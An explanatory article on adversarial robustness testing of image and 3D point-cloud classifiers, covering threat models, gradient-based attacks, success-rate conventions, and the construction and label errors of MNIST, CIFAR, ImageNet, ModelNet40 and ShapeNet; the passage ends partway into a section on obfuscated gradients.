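# Benchmark datasets for the adversarial robustness of image and 3D shape classifiers, and how they differ from real sensing

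## How a classifier is tested against adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or the digit 7. A shape classifier does the same for a 3D object. Almost all classifiers of both kinds are now neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. Researchers then run the trained classifier on a test set, which contains labelled examples not used in training. The share it labels correctly is its clean accuracy, where "clean" means that nobody has altered the inputs.

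Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when somebody has deliberately altered its input to cause a mistake. Researchers measure it mostly on a few tidy datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs), and for 3D shapes ModelNet40 and ShapeNet, which consist of objects drawn in design software. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would flip a network's answer, and found changes that were almost invisible. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", though they looked unchanged to a person.

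An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still name it correctly. If someone redraws a 7 until it is a 1, a classifier that answers "1" has made no mistake. Formal definitions differ on what counts as wrong. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists three criteria: the new label may have to differ from the label the classifier gave before the change, from the true label of the altered input, or from the true label of the original input. The three are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the change is small. They give different results for inputs that the classifier got wrong before the change, which makes adversarial examples harder to count.

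*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why such small changes suffice. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every value rises by ε where its weight is positive and falls by ε where its weight is negative, the score rises by ε·m·n. This change can be large even when ε is tiny, because n is about 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If the values change at random instead, the effects mostly cancel. Real networks are more than weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for this effect to matter. The explanation may be incomplete. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at several resolutions and found that higher resolution made attacks easier, but they left open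 whether the cause is the geometry of large inputs or the design of the networks.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* as a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Otherwise, they point out, the claim is either impossible to refute or very easy to refute.

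A threat model usually defines the attacker's capabilities by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change it allows. An image can be represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour, and δ is the list of changes to those numbers. The size of δ is usually measured in one of two ways.

L∞ budget: max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

L2 budget: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε

The L∞ budget limits the change to each number separately, so the attacker may change all of them slightly. The L2 budget limits the total change, which the attacker may spread across many numbers or concentrate in a few. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that uses ε = 8/255 for L∞ and ε = 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, and ε = 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet. (The 255 comes from ordinary image files, which store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255.) These budgets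 are not interchangeable, so a robustness figure is of little use without its norm and ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker could also use the whole L2 budget to shift a single number by half the brightness range, about sixteen times what the L∞ budget allows.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that they needed only modestly larger changes to the input, and that the gap narrowed as resolution increased.

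The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows, from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot look inside the target computes adversarial examples on another model and tries them on the target. Robustness research mostly assumes the white-box case because, as in cryptography, a defence that depends on nobody knowing how it works does not stay secure for long. Carlini and colleagues also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test. In their view, results against off-the-shelf attacks alone have very little value.

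### How an attack finds the change

Training lowers a quantity called the loss, L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network with parameters θ gives the image x a label far from the correct one, y. Training adjusts θ. A gradient-based attack leaves θ alone and adjusts the pixels, to push the loss up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does so in one step:

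x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each pixel value. FGSM uses only the sign of each response and shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.007, about one brightness step in an ordinary image file, this was enough to change the prediction of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the patient version:

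xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

PGD takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient and steps again; Π returns the image to the budget if a step takes it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from random points within the budget and made it the standard test. Their CIFAR-10 network shows how much the choice of attack matters. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean test images. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. At the same budget, it was 86.0% against PGD examples computed on a copy of the network with ordinary training.

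A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that it gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, as Croce and colleagues explain, so researchers run attacks and report the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still estimates robust accuracy this way on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Results can also depend on how an attack is implemented. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result that any known attack achieved, and one attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another.

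The same machinery yields the best-known defence. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the network as it learns and trains it on the resulting adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues write this as a contest, in which training picks θ to minimise the average of the worst loss the attacker can cause:

min over θ of the average of ( max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

In an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget withstood FGSM but had no resistance to PGD, so they trained with PGD instead. Adversarial training somewhat lowers accuracy on clean images, which was 95.2% for their CIFAR-10 design when it was trained only on clean images.

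### Point clouds and PointNet

A classifier can take a 3D shape as a point cloud, a set of (x, y, z) coordinates sampled from the object's surface. Unlike pixels, the points have no order and do not lie on a grid. If 1,024 points represent a chair, listing them in a different order does not change the shape, so the classifier should give the same answer.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, solved this with a design that *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) condenses to one line:

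f(X) = ρ( max φ(x) ), with the maximum over all points x in the cloud X

PointNet applies a small network φ to each point separately to produce a list of features. For each feature, it keeps only the largest value across all points, a step called max pooling, and a second network ρ converts these maxima into a score for each class. A maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, so the scores do not depend on the order of the points. The scores depend only on the points that supply a maximum, so the others can be removed without changing the output. Qi and colleagues call the points that supply a maximum "critical points", and these tend to trace the object's skeleton. When Qi and colleagues deleted half the points at random, accuracy on ModelNet40 fell by only 3.8 percentage points.

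This makes PointNet robust to accidental loss of points, but not to deliberate attack. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) used a gradient-based search to shift the points of ModelNet40 shapes very slightly, and made PointNet give the wrong label they had chosen every time. They also added points, which an attacker can't do to an image of fixed size. When adding small clusters, they started the search at the critical points of shapes in the target class, exploiting the same feature that protects PointNet from random loss. The altered clouds rarely fooled other networks. The shifted ones fooled PointNet++, a successor to PointNet, 3.9% of the time and a second PointNet with different starting weights 5.5% of the time.

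*Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) sorts later attacks into those that add, delete or move points. The L2 formula works for moved points because each has an original to compare with. When the number of points changes, the formula no longer works, and researchers use distances between whole clouds instead, such as the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances.

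### Ten images, several scores

Suppose a classifier labels 9 of 10 test images correctly, and 5 of those 9 are still labeled correctly after an attack within some budget. Its robust accuracy is 5 out of 10, or 50%. The attack succeeded on 4 of the 9 images that were labeled correctly before it, so its success rate is 44%. Some papers instead compute the success rate over all 10 images, which makes it 100% minus robust accuracy, or 50%. The table compares this classifier with one that labels only 6 images correctly before the attack and also 5 after it.

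| Figure | 9 right, then 5 | 6 right, then 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Attack success rate, initially correct images only | 44% (4 of 9) | 17% (1 of 6) |
| Attack success rate, all images | 50% | 50% |
| Fall in accuracy | 40 points | 10 points |

The second classifier seems far more robust when the success rate is measured over initially correct images, but only because it classified fewer images correctly to begin with. The success rate over all images has the opposite fault, because it counts existing mistakes as successes for the attack. An attack that changed nothing would score 10% against the first classifier and 40% against the second.

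Both conventions are in current use. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only initially correct inputs, while Cinà and colleagues and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divide by all inputs. The name of the metric doesn't show which convention a paper uses. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar image classifiers, notes that "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" have all been used for the same quantity. A reader who has the clean accuracy can convert, since robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate over initially correct inputs). Here that is 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

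The conversion assumes that an image misclassified before the attack stays misclassified. If the attack runs on all ten images, it may accidentally make the classifier label the tenth one correctly. Five correct answers afterwards could then include only four of the nine images that were originally classified correctly. The true success rate would be 5 of 9, or 56%, but this can't be determined from the accuracy alone. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, across 36 models and 19 attacks, success rates estimated from accuracy alone were about 3 percentage points too low on average.

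### Four tests that share a name

The tests described so far measure a classifier's worst-case performance within a perturbation budget. People also call a classifier "robust" if it withstands random corruption, a new viewpoint or sensor, or an attack on a physical object. A good result on one of these kinds of test is weak evidence that the classifier will do well on the others.

Random corruption means noise, blur or missing points that arise without an attacker, and the score is an average over many random cases. A classifier can do well on this average and still fail completely in the worst case. Szegedy and colleagues attacked a small MNIST network that got every image wrong after adversarial changes of average size 0.058, but none wrong after random noise of size 0.1. Random trials are also bad at exposing rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million trials have about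 a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs one time in a billion. They argue that a classifier that withstands a determined attacker should also withstand random corruption, but this holds only when the corruption stays within the attacker's budget. Random noise of size 0.1 exceeds a budget of 8/255 on about three-quarters of pixel values. *ModelNet40-E* (2025), a point-cloud benchmark with simulated sensor noise, describes natural corruption as arguably the more critical problem for real use, which seems right where nobody has a motive to attack.

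A new viewpoint or sensor is a case of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training data and what the classifier meets later. Moving a camera around a chair changes nearly every pixel but not the label. Szegedy and colleagues noted that views of one object from different angles lie far apart in pixel space, so a small perturbation limit ε does not cover them. A scanner that produces point clouds from one position records only the surfaces facing it, so the missing half of the chair is all on one side, unlike the random deletions that PointNet tolerated well.

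In a physical attack, someone alters a real object or scene, and the change reaches the classifier only through a sensor. Most researchers who study adversarial examples skip that step and assume, often without saying so, that the attacker sets the pixel values directly. Carlini and colleagues accept that L∞ and L2 budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are well defined and because they think a classifier that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. An attack's success within these budgets is weaker evidence that it would work physically. A change of one brightness step, like the one that misled GoogLeNet, is the smallest an image file can record, and a printed or painted version would have to survive lighting, distance and camera noise. Xiang and colleagues concede in a footnote that how to produce the points they scattered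 around their shapes in the real world is still an open question.

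## What the standard image and 3D shape datasets contain

Researchers mostly take the starting inputs for these tests from the same few public datasets. Their makers built them to compare classifiers on ordinary inputs, without attackers in mind. People who study attacks adopted the datasets later, largely because they were easy to work with and other researchers already had results on them.

Researchers use datasets with small inputs partly because attacks and adversarial training take a lot of computation. A 40-step PGD attack takes 40 gradient computations per image, and adversarial training with seven steps takes about eight times the computation of ordinary training. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 attack steps per image on MNIST, 40 on CIFAR-10 and no more than 10 on ImageNet. Researchers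 also have reason to reuse the datasets from earlier papers because they can compare scores only on the same images.

| Dataset | Training / test | One input | Classes | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28×28 grey (784 numbers) | 10 | L∞ 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32×32 colour (3,072 numbers) | 10 | L∞ 8/255 or L2 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32×32 colour | 100 | L∞ 8/255 |
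| ImageNet (2012 version) | about 1.28 million / 50,000 | 224×224 colour (150,528 numbers) | 1,000 | L∞ 4/255 |
| SVHN | 73,257 / 26,032 | 32×32 colour | 10 | often L∞ 8/255 |
| GTSRB | about 39,000 / 12,000 | colour, varying size | 43 | often L∞ 8/255 |
| ModelNet40 | 9,843 / 2,468 | 1,024 points (3,072 numbers) | 40 | no agreed value |
| ShapeNetCore | about 51,300 in all | usually 1,024 or 2,048 points | 55 | no agreed value |

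A CIFAR-10 image holds the same amount of data as a cloud of 1,024 points, and an ImageNet image holds 49 times as much.

### MNIST and the threshold at one half

MNIST consists of white handwritten digits on a black background. Christopher Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun made it in the early 1990s from scanned characters that NIST had collected. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), two thousand Census Bureau employees wrote the digits in NIST's training data, and five hundred high school students wrote those in its test data. Burges, Cortes and LeCun mixed the two groups.

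The exact procedure for making MNIST was then lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed it by matching MNIST images against the NIST originals until the two agreed almost pixel for pixel. The originals are 128×128 scans in which each pixel is either ink or paper. The makers of MNIST cropped each digit, shrank it to fit a 20×20 box, and placed it in a 28×28 frame with its centre of gravity in the middle, though a rounding error puts it half a pixel off. The shrinking produced the grey at the edges of the strokes, because a new pixel that covers both ink and paper gets a value in between.

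The test set is also easy because its last 4,999 digits, written by only 48 Census Bureau employees, are so clean that they add little to the total error. Students wrote the first 5,001. Yadav and Bottou recovered the 50,000 test digits that the makers had left out of the published set. LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s, got 0.82% of the published test digits wrong and 1.08% of the recovered ones. Classifiers kept their ranking on the recovered digits, though their error rates rose slightly.

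The softened black-and-white drawing is what makes MNIST a special case for robustness. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value v before the classifier receives it:

T(v) = 1 if v ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0

At the usual budget of ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to no more than 0.3 and lower a white one from 1 to no less than 0.7. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 undoes both changes. The same holds for any ε below 0.5, so the attack has no effect on a purely black-and-white image. Only grey pixels within ε of the 0.5 threshold can flip, and MNIST has few of them. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of MNIST pixels are near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. That means about 59 of the 784 pixels in a digit lie between 0.2 and 0.8, where a budget of 0.3 could flip them. Chen and colleagues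 counted these pixels directly and found 47 in the median image.

Xiang and colleagues showed the effect in a small side experiment in their paper on point clouds. They attacked a LeNet with FGSM and recorded its accuracy on the altered digits before and after binarising them (rounding each pixel to black or white). They also converted each binarised digit into 256 points and gave those to a PointNet.

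| ε | LeNet, grey digits | LeNet, binarised digits | PointNet, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 70.7% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| 0.3 | 18.7% | 86.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 75.4% | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 28.0% | 63.8% |

Binarising lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points and raises accuracy at ε = 0.3 from 18.7% to 86.2%. It stops working at ε = 0.5, the smallest perturbation that lets a black pixel reach the threshold. Xiang and colleagues read the last column as promising evidence for PointNet and attributed part of its robustness to max pooling. That seems generous, because rounding alone accounts for most of the gain and the attack never targeted PointNet.

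The attack was also weak and not adaptive. Xiang and colleagues computed the single FGSM step on the plain LeNet and did not account for the rounding that came afterwards, so the 86.2% might not reflect real robustness.

Chen and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the attack took the rounding into account. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so a gradient-based attack gets a gradient of zero. They therefore used the real rounding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. After 100 attack steps at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network's accuracy was 0.00% without rounding, 75.39% with rounding to two levels, and 80.91% with rounding and retraining on rounded digits. Rounding raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 92.72% to 97.32%. Rounding therefore still helps against an attacker who knows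 about it, but less than the FGSM figures suggest.

They proved part of this by listing, for each test image, every black-and-white pattern that an attacker could reach by flipping grey pixels, and checking the network's answer on all of them. At ε = 0.1, this proved 96.43% of the test digits safe from any attack. At ε = 0.3, the number of patterns grew so much that they could prove only 4.31% safe. The best attack on the same defence at ε = 0.3 left about 97% correct, so the true robust accuracy was somewhere between 4.31% and about 97%.

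Adversarial training can also lead a network to threshold its input. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their adversarially trained MNIST network had become little more than a set of thresholds, producing three copies of the digit, each cut off at a different level. They tried to build this and the network's other peculiarities in by hand, without adversarial training, but failed. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that a thresholding layer alone brought a simple network close to the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. A high robustness score on MNIST may therefore reflect the dataset's nearly black-and-white pixels more than general progress in defence.

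Rounding pixel values to a few levels does not carry over to photographs. Chen and colleagues counted about 4 million distinct pixel colours in the CIFAR-10 training images and found no clear gaps between clusters. With only two levels per colour channel, the clean accuracy of an ordinary network dropped from 95.01% to 38.30%. With many levels, the boundaries between levels are so close together that a small change pushes a pixel across one. For an adversarially trained network at 8/255, the best choice of levels raised accuracy under attack from 45.50% to 47.20%. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports a robust model for binarised MNIST, but also shows theoretically that even a perfect decision boundary cannot be robust when inputs are uniformly spread. It concludes that some datasets may be too unrepresentative for comparing defences.

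Even a classifier that is perfectly "robust" within such a large budget can make mistakes that no person would. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the reverse of adversarial examples: changes that make people read a different digit but disappear when a thresholding classifier rounds the pixel values. The classifier therefore gives its original answer with high confidence, although that answer is now wrong.

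Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) called MNIST far from solved in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, because changes that were small or made no sense to a human could still fool every network. MNIST is easy under its usual L∞ budget, but the thresholding that makes it easy helps mainly against L∞ attackers. Raising one black pixel to the threshold uses an L2 distance of 0.5, so an L2 budget of 1.5 is enough to flip nine of them.

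### CIFAR, ImageNet and two datasets from the street

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at the University of Toronto and released them in 2009. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 pictures in each of ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same total number of pictures divided among a hundred classes, with only 500 training pictures per class. CIFAR-10 is a workable compromise for robustness researchers because its pictures are real photographs, on which thresholding fails, but are small enough that a university group can run adversarial training on them.

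The CIFAR images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web image search results shrunk to 32×32 pixels. A search engine finds a photograph of a frog, for example, because the word "frog" appears near it on the web. The photographer chose the angle and the moment, and most people center the animal and wait until nothing blocks it, so awkward views and obstructions are rare even before the images are collected. Photographs also lose true size and distance, so a toy truck and a real one can fill the same number of pixels.

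Shrinking removes fine detail and nearly every trace of the sensor. If the original measured 640×480 pixels, each new pixel averages about 300 old ones, which cuts independent random noise by a factor of about 17. A student then looked at the shrunken picture and kept it if it was a photograph with one prominent frog in it. Students could keep a partly hidden frog if they still recognised it, so the dataset contains some occlusion but no doubtful cases. Background and lighting also remain, though only as patches of colour a few pixels wide. The attacker's budget applies to the 3,072 numbers that make up the finished image.

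ImageNet is closer to ordinary photography. The full collection holds more than 14 million images in some 20,000 categories, but robustness research nearly always uses the 1,000-class version from a 2012 competition. The organisers did not publish the test labels, so researchers test on the 50,000 validation images instead (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*). The photographs vary in size, and the standard preparation scales each one and crops it to 224×224 pixels, removing whatever was near the edges.

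ImageNet's narrow classes and large images affect how its attack results should be read. More than a hundred of the classes are dog breeds, and an untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the predicted label from one terrier breed to another. A budget of 4/255 allows half as much change to each pixel value as the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10, but ImageNet images have 49 times as many values, so the total L2 change can reach 6.1, against 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Attacks on larger images also take more computation, so many papers use a sample. Chen and colleagues used 6,000 images chosen by the organisers of an attack and defence competition.

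Two smaller datasets consist of street photographs. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from Google's street photographs. It has the same ten classes as MNIST, but its images include colour, shadows and parts of neighbouring digits, so their pixels don't separate clearly into black and white. Researchers often use it as a third test alongside the two usual ones, as in Robey (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. GTSRB (German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark) contains photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign against real backgrounds and in varying light. It appeals to researchers because a car misreading a stop sign is the standard example of why adversarial robustness matters.

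GTSRB also shows how much a robustness figure depends on the dataset. Chen and colleagues used the same adversarial training and the same 40-step attack, with a budget of 8/255, on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack was 74.34% on GTSRB and 45.50% on CIFAR-10. People design traffic signs to look different from one another, which probably helps. Chen and colleagues had also removed sign photographs with an average brightness below 50 on the scale of 0 to 255, partly because small changes fool a classifier more easily on dark images. That decision is defensible for a study of rounding, but cars also have to recognise signs at dusk.

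### How a CAD model becomes 1,024 points

ModelNet40 consists of CAD models that people drew in design software and uploaded to the web, not photographs or scans. Wu, Song and colleagues (2014) collected them for *3D ShapeNets* to train a network of the same name, which is distinct from the ShapeNet dataset described below. They searched 3D Warehouse and Yobi3D for common kinds of object and found 151,128 models in 660 categories. Paid online workers looked at thumbnails and confirmed or rejected each category label. Wu and colleagues then checked the models by hand.

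ModelNet40, the widely used 40-class part of ModelNet, has 12,311 models, 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Some papers give 9,840 for training, including *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (Uy, Pham and colleagues, 2019), which used the copy that Qi and colleagues had prepared for PointNet. The classes range from 84 bowls to 989 chairs, and a classifier can do well overall while doing worse on the rare ones. *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* lists PointNet's accuracy as 89.2% over all test shapes but 86.2% when averaged over the 40 classes.

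A chair in the dataset passes through several stages before it reaches a classifier, and each stage removes something that a robot looking at a real chair would have to deal with.

A CAD model of a chair is a mesh of flat polygons with exact coordinates. It has no scratches or measurement errors, and its back and underside are as complete as its front. Wu and colleagues deleted everything in the file except the chair, including floors and the human figures that designers add to show scale. This removed the background and anything that might have stood in front of the chair.

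In the original ModelNet40 experiment, Wu and colleagues took 100 models from each of the 40 classes and rotated each one in 30-degree steps about the vertical axis, so their network received every model in 12 orientations. Xiang and colleagues used an aligned version of the dataset, which they credit to later researchers. In this version, objects of the same class all face the same way, which removes orientation as a source of difficulty.

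A program then picks 1,024 points evenly from the surface, which makes the cloud differ from any real scan. A depth sensor measures along rays from its own position, so it misses the far side of the chair and gets fewer points from distant surfaces. If the rays spread out at fixed angles, the same seat twice as far away gets about a quarter as many points. Sampling the whole surface evenly removes both the occlusion and the sensor's characteristic pattern. The cloud also lacks colour and material, because it contains only coordinates.

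Finally, the program centres the cloud and scales it to fit a ball of radius 1. This removes the object's true size, so an airliner and a cup come out equally large. A fixed attack budget in these units therefore allows different physical shifts on different objects. Shifting a point by 0.01 represents 20 centimetres on an airliner 40 metres long, but about half a millimetre on a cup 10 centimetres high. In practice there is no standard budget. Xiang and colleagues set no limit in advance and searched for the smallest change that would succeed.

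Uy and colleagues describe the result as complete, well segmented and free of noise, and in response they built their own dataset, ScanObjectNN, from scans of real rooms. But *ModelNet40-E* notes that clean, even clouds are easy to process, which is much of why the dataset became standard. *Enhancing 3D Point Cloud Classification with ModelNet-R and Point-SkipNet* (Saeid, Salarpour and MohajerAnsari, 2025) adds that the dataset is easy to obtain and has settled training procedures. Attackers can also measure their changes easily, because the original has no noise and every displaced point comes from the attack.

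*Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2027) still includes ModelNet40 and ShapeNet, as clouds of 1,024 points scaled to a unit sphere, alongside three collections of real products, rooms and buildings. The paper notes that researchers have trained and tested almost all advances in point-based networks on clean, aligned CAD models.

### ShapeNet

ShapeNet is the larger collection. When Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues described it in *ShapeNet* (2015), they had indexed about 3 million models and sorted 220,000 of them into 3,135 categories. Most research uses a cleaner subset called ShapeNetCore, which has about 51,300 different models in 55 classes. The listed class sizes add up to 57,386, presumably because a model can belong to more than one class. Uy and colleagues note that researchers use ShapeNet mainly to label the parts of an object,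 such as the legs and back of a chair, and less often to name the whole object.

Chang and colleagues searched an online repository, using each search term as the initial label, and had people check the results in order of popularity until fewer than 2% of the models matched the category. They separated single objects from whole scenes and set aside billboards, which are flat planes with pictures painted on them, often used to represent people and trees. They also aligned the models within each category, partly by algorithm and partly by hand.

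ShapeNet is a weaker check on results from ModelNet than its size suggests, because Chang and colleagues drew on 3D Warehouse and Yobi3D, the same two sources that Wu and colleagues had used for ModelNet. An attack that works on both datasets has succeeded twice on much the same kind of object. ShapeNet's selection is also narrow, with tables, cars, chairs and airplanes making up nearly half of the ShapeNetCore entries and caps only 56 of them. Chang and colleagues acknowledge a strong bias towards rigid, man-made objects. They suggest that plants and animals are harder to draw in CAD software, and that people who download models mostly want furniture and vehicles.

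ShapeNetSem, a subset of ShapeNet with 12,000 models in 270 categories, records real-world dimensions and estimates of weight, which ModelNet40 discards. An attack could in principle use the dimensions to set its perturbation budget in millimetres, but the usual scaling to a unit ball removes this information.

### Wrong labels and doubtful classes

Robust accuracy is measured against the dataset's labels, some of which are wrong. Northcutt and colleagues looked for label errors in ten well-known test sets. They used an algorithm to flag images whose label disagreed with a trained network's confident prediction. Then they showed each flagged image to five online workers and counted the label as an error if fewer than three agreed with it.

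| Test set | Images flagged | Confirmed label errors | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation images) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

Nobody checked the images that the algorithm did not flag, so the true shares of errors are probably higher. However, many of the 2,916 ImageNet images counted as errors were not clearly mislabelled. Only 1,428 had a clearly better label. In another 597, the workers saw both the labelled object and the one that the algorithm proposed, and for 598 they did not agree on an answer.

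Label errors have a limited effect on ordinary accuracy. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting or removing the wrong labels did not change the ranking of classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also found that larger networks were more likely to reproduce the wrong labels, and that a modest increase in mislabeled images on ImageNet would put ResNet-18 ahead of the larger ResNet-50.

Their study did not cover adversarial attacks, whose success is harder to measure when labels are wrong. If an image of a cat is labelled "dog" and classified as "dog", it counts as correctly classified. An attack that changes the classification to "cat" then counts as successful, even though the new classification is right. Photographs with two objects cause the same problem, since an attack may only change the classification from one object to the other. CIFAR-10 has 54 bad labels in 10,000, so they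 hardly matter there, but on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet bad labels could obscure differences of a few points between defences.

No comparable survey covers all of ModelNet40's classes, but Saeid and colleagues checked five of the most confusing ones: plant, flower pot, vase, cup and bowl. They found mislabelled shapes, including a range hood labelled as a vase, and nearly flat shapes with no volume, which Wu and colleagues' cleaning had apparently missed. They also attribute some of the confusion to scaling, because objects of very different sizes look alike once they are all scaled to fill the same ball. Their corrected version, ModelNet-R, redefines the five classes: a plant is a plant on its own, a flower pot is a pot together with its plant, a vase is an empty pot, a cup must have a handle, and a bowl is wide and low.

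| Original class | Shapes | Kept | Moved to another class | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower pot | 169 | 91 | 77 | 1 |
| Plant | 339 | 152 | 171 | 16 |
| Vase | 575 | 571 | 2 | 2 |
| Cup | 99 | 43 | 56 | 0 |
| Bowl | 84 | 60 | 24 | 0 |

ModelNet-R puts 330 of these 1,266 shapes in a different class and omits 19. More than half of the cups are no longer in the cup class, and nearly all of those are now labeled as vases. Many of these changes redefine a class rather than correct a mistake. Many people would call a small vessel without a handle a cup, but ModelNet-R labels it a vase because the two classes needed a boundary.

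Every network that Saeid and colleagues retrained on ModelNet-R, the new version, became more accurate. PointNet rose from 89.20% to 91.39%, and PointMLP, the most accurate of them, rose from 94.10% to 95.33%. Because both the training and test shapes had changed, these gains could come from better training data or a fairer test set. The ranking also shifted slightly. PointNet++ was 2.2 points behind DGCNN, another network, on the original dataset, but the two were level at about 94% on ModelNet-R.

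These corrections affect 2.8% of ModelNet40, while Uy and colleagues put the gap between the leading networks of 2019 at less than one percentage point. Labels also matter for attacks, because a changed answer is a mistake only if the right name is clear. If an attack turns a handleless cup into a "vase", people might not have agreed on the object's name even before the attack.

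## How robustness scores on image datasets are produced and reported

Once the images, labels and perturbation budget are fixed, a classifier's robustness score depends on how strong the attack is. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist, so the score overstates the classifier's robustness. Much of today's testing procedure exists because researchers repeatedly relied on weak attacks in the 2010s, usually without realizing it.

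### Defences that hid the gradient

A defence can stop a gradient-based attack by making the gradient useless, even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this effect "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

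Some of the seven contained a step, such as rounding, that leaves the gradient zero or missing. Athalye and colleagues replaced this step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a method they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Chen and colleagues also did this in their attack on rounded MNIST digits. If the step returns nearly the same image it receives, as a noise filter does, the attacker can leave it out of the gradient computation.

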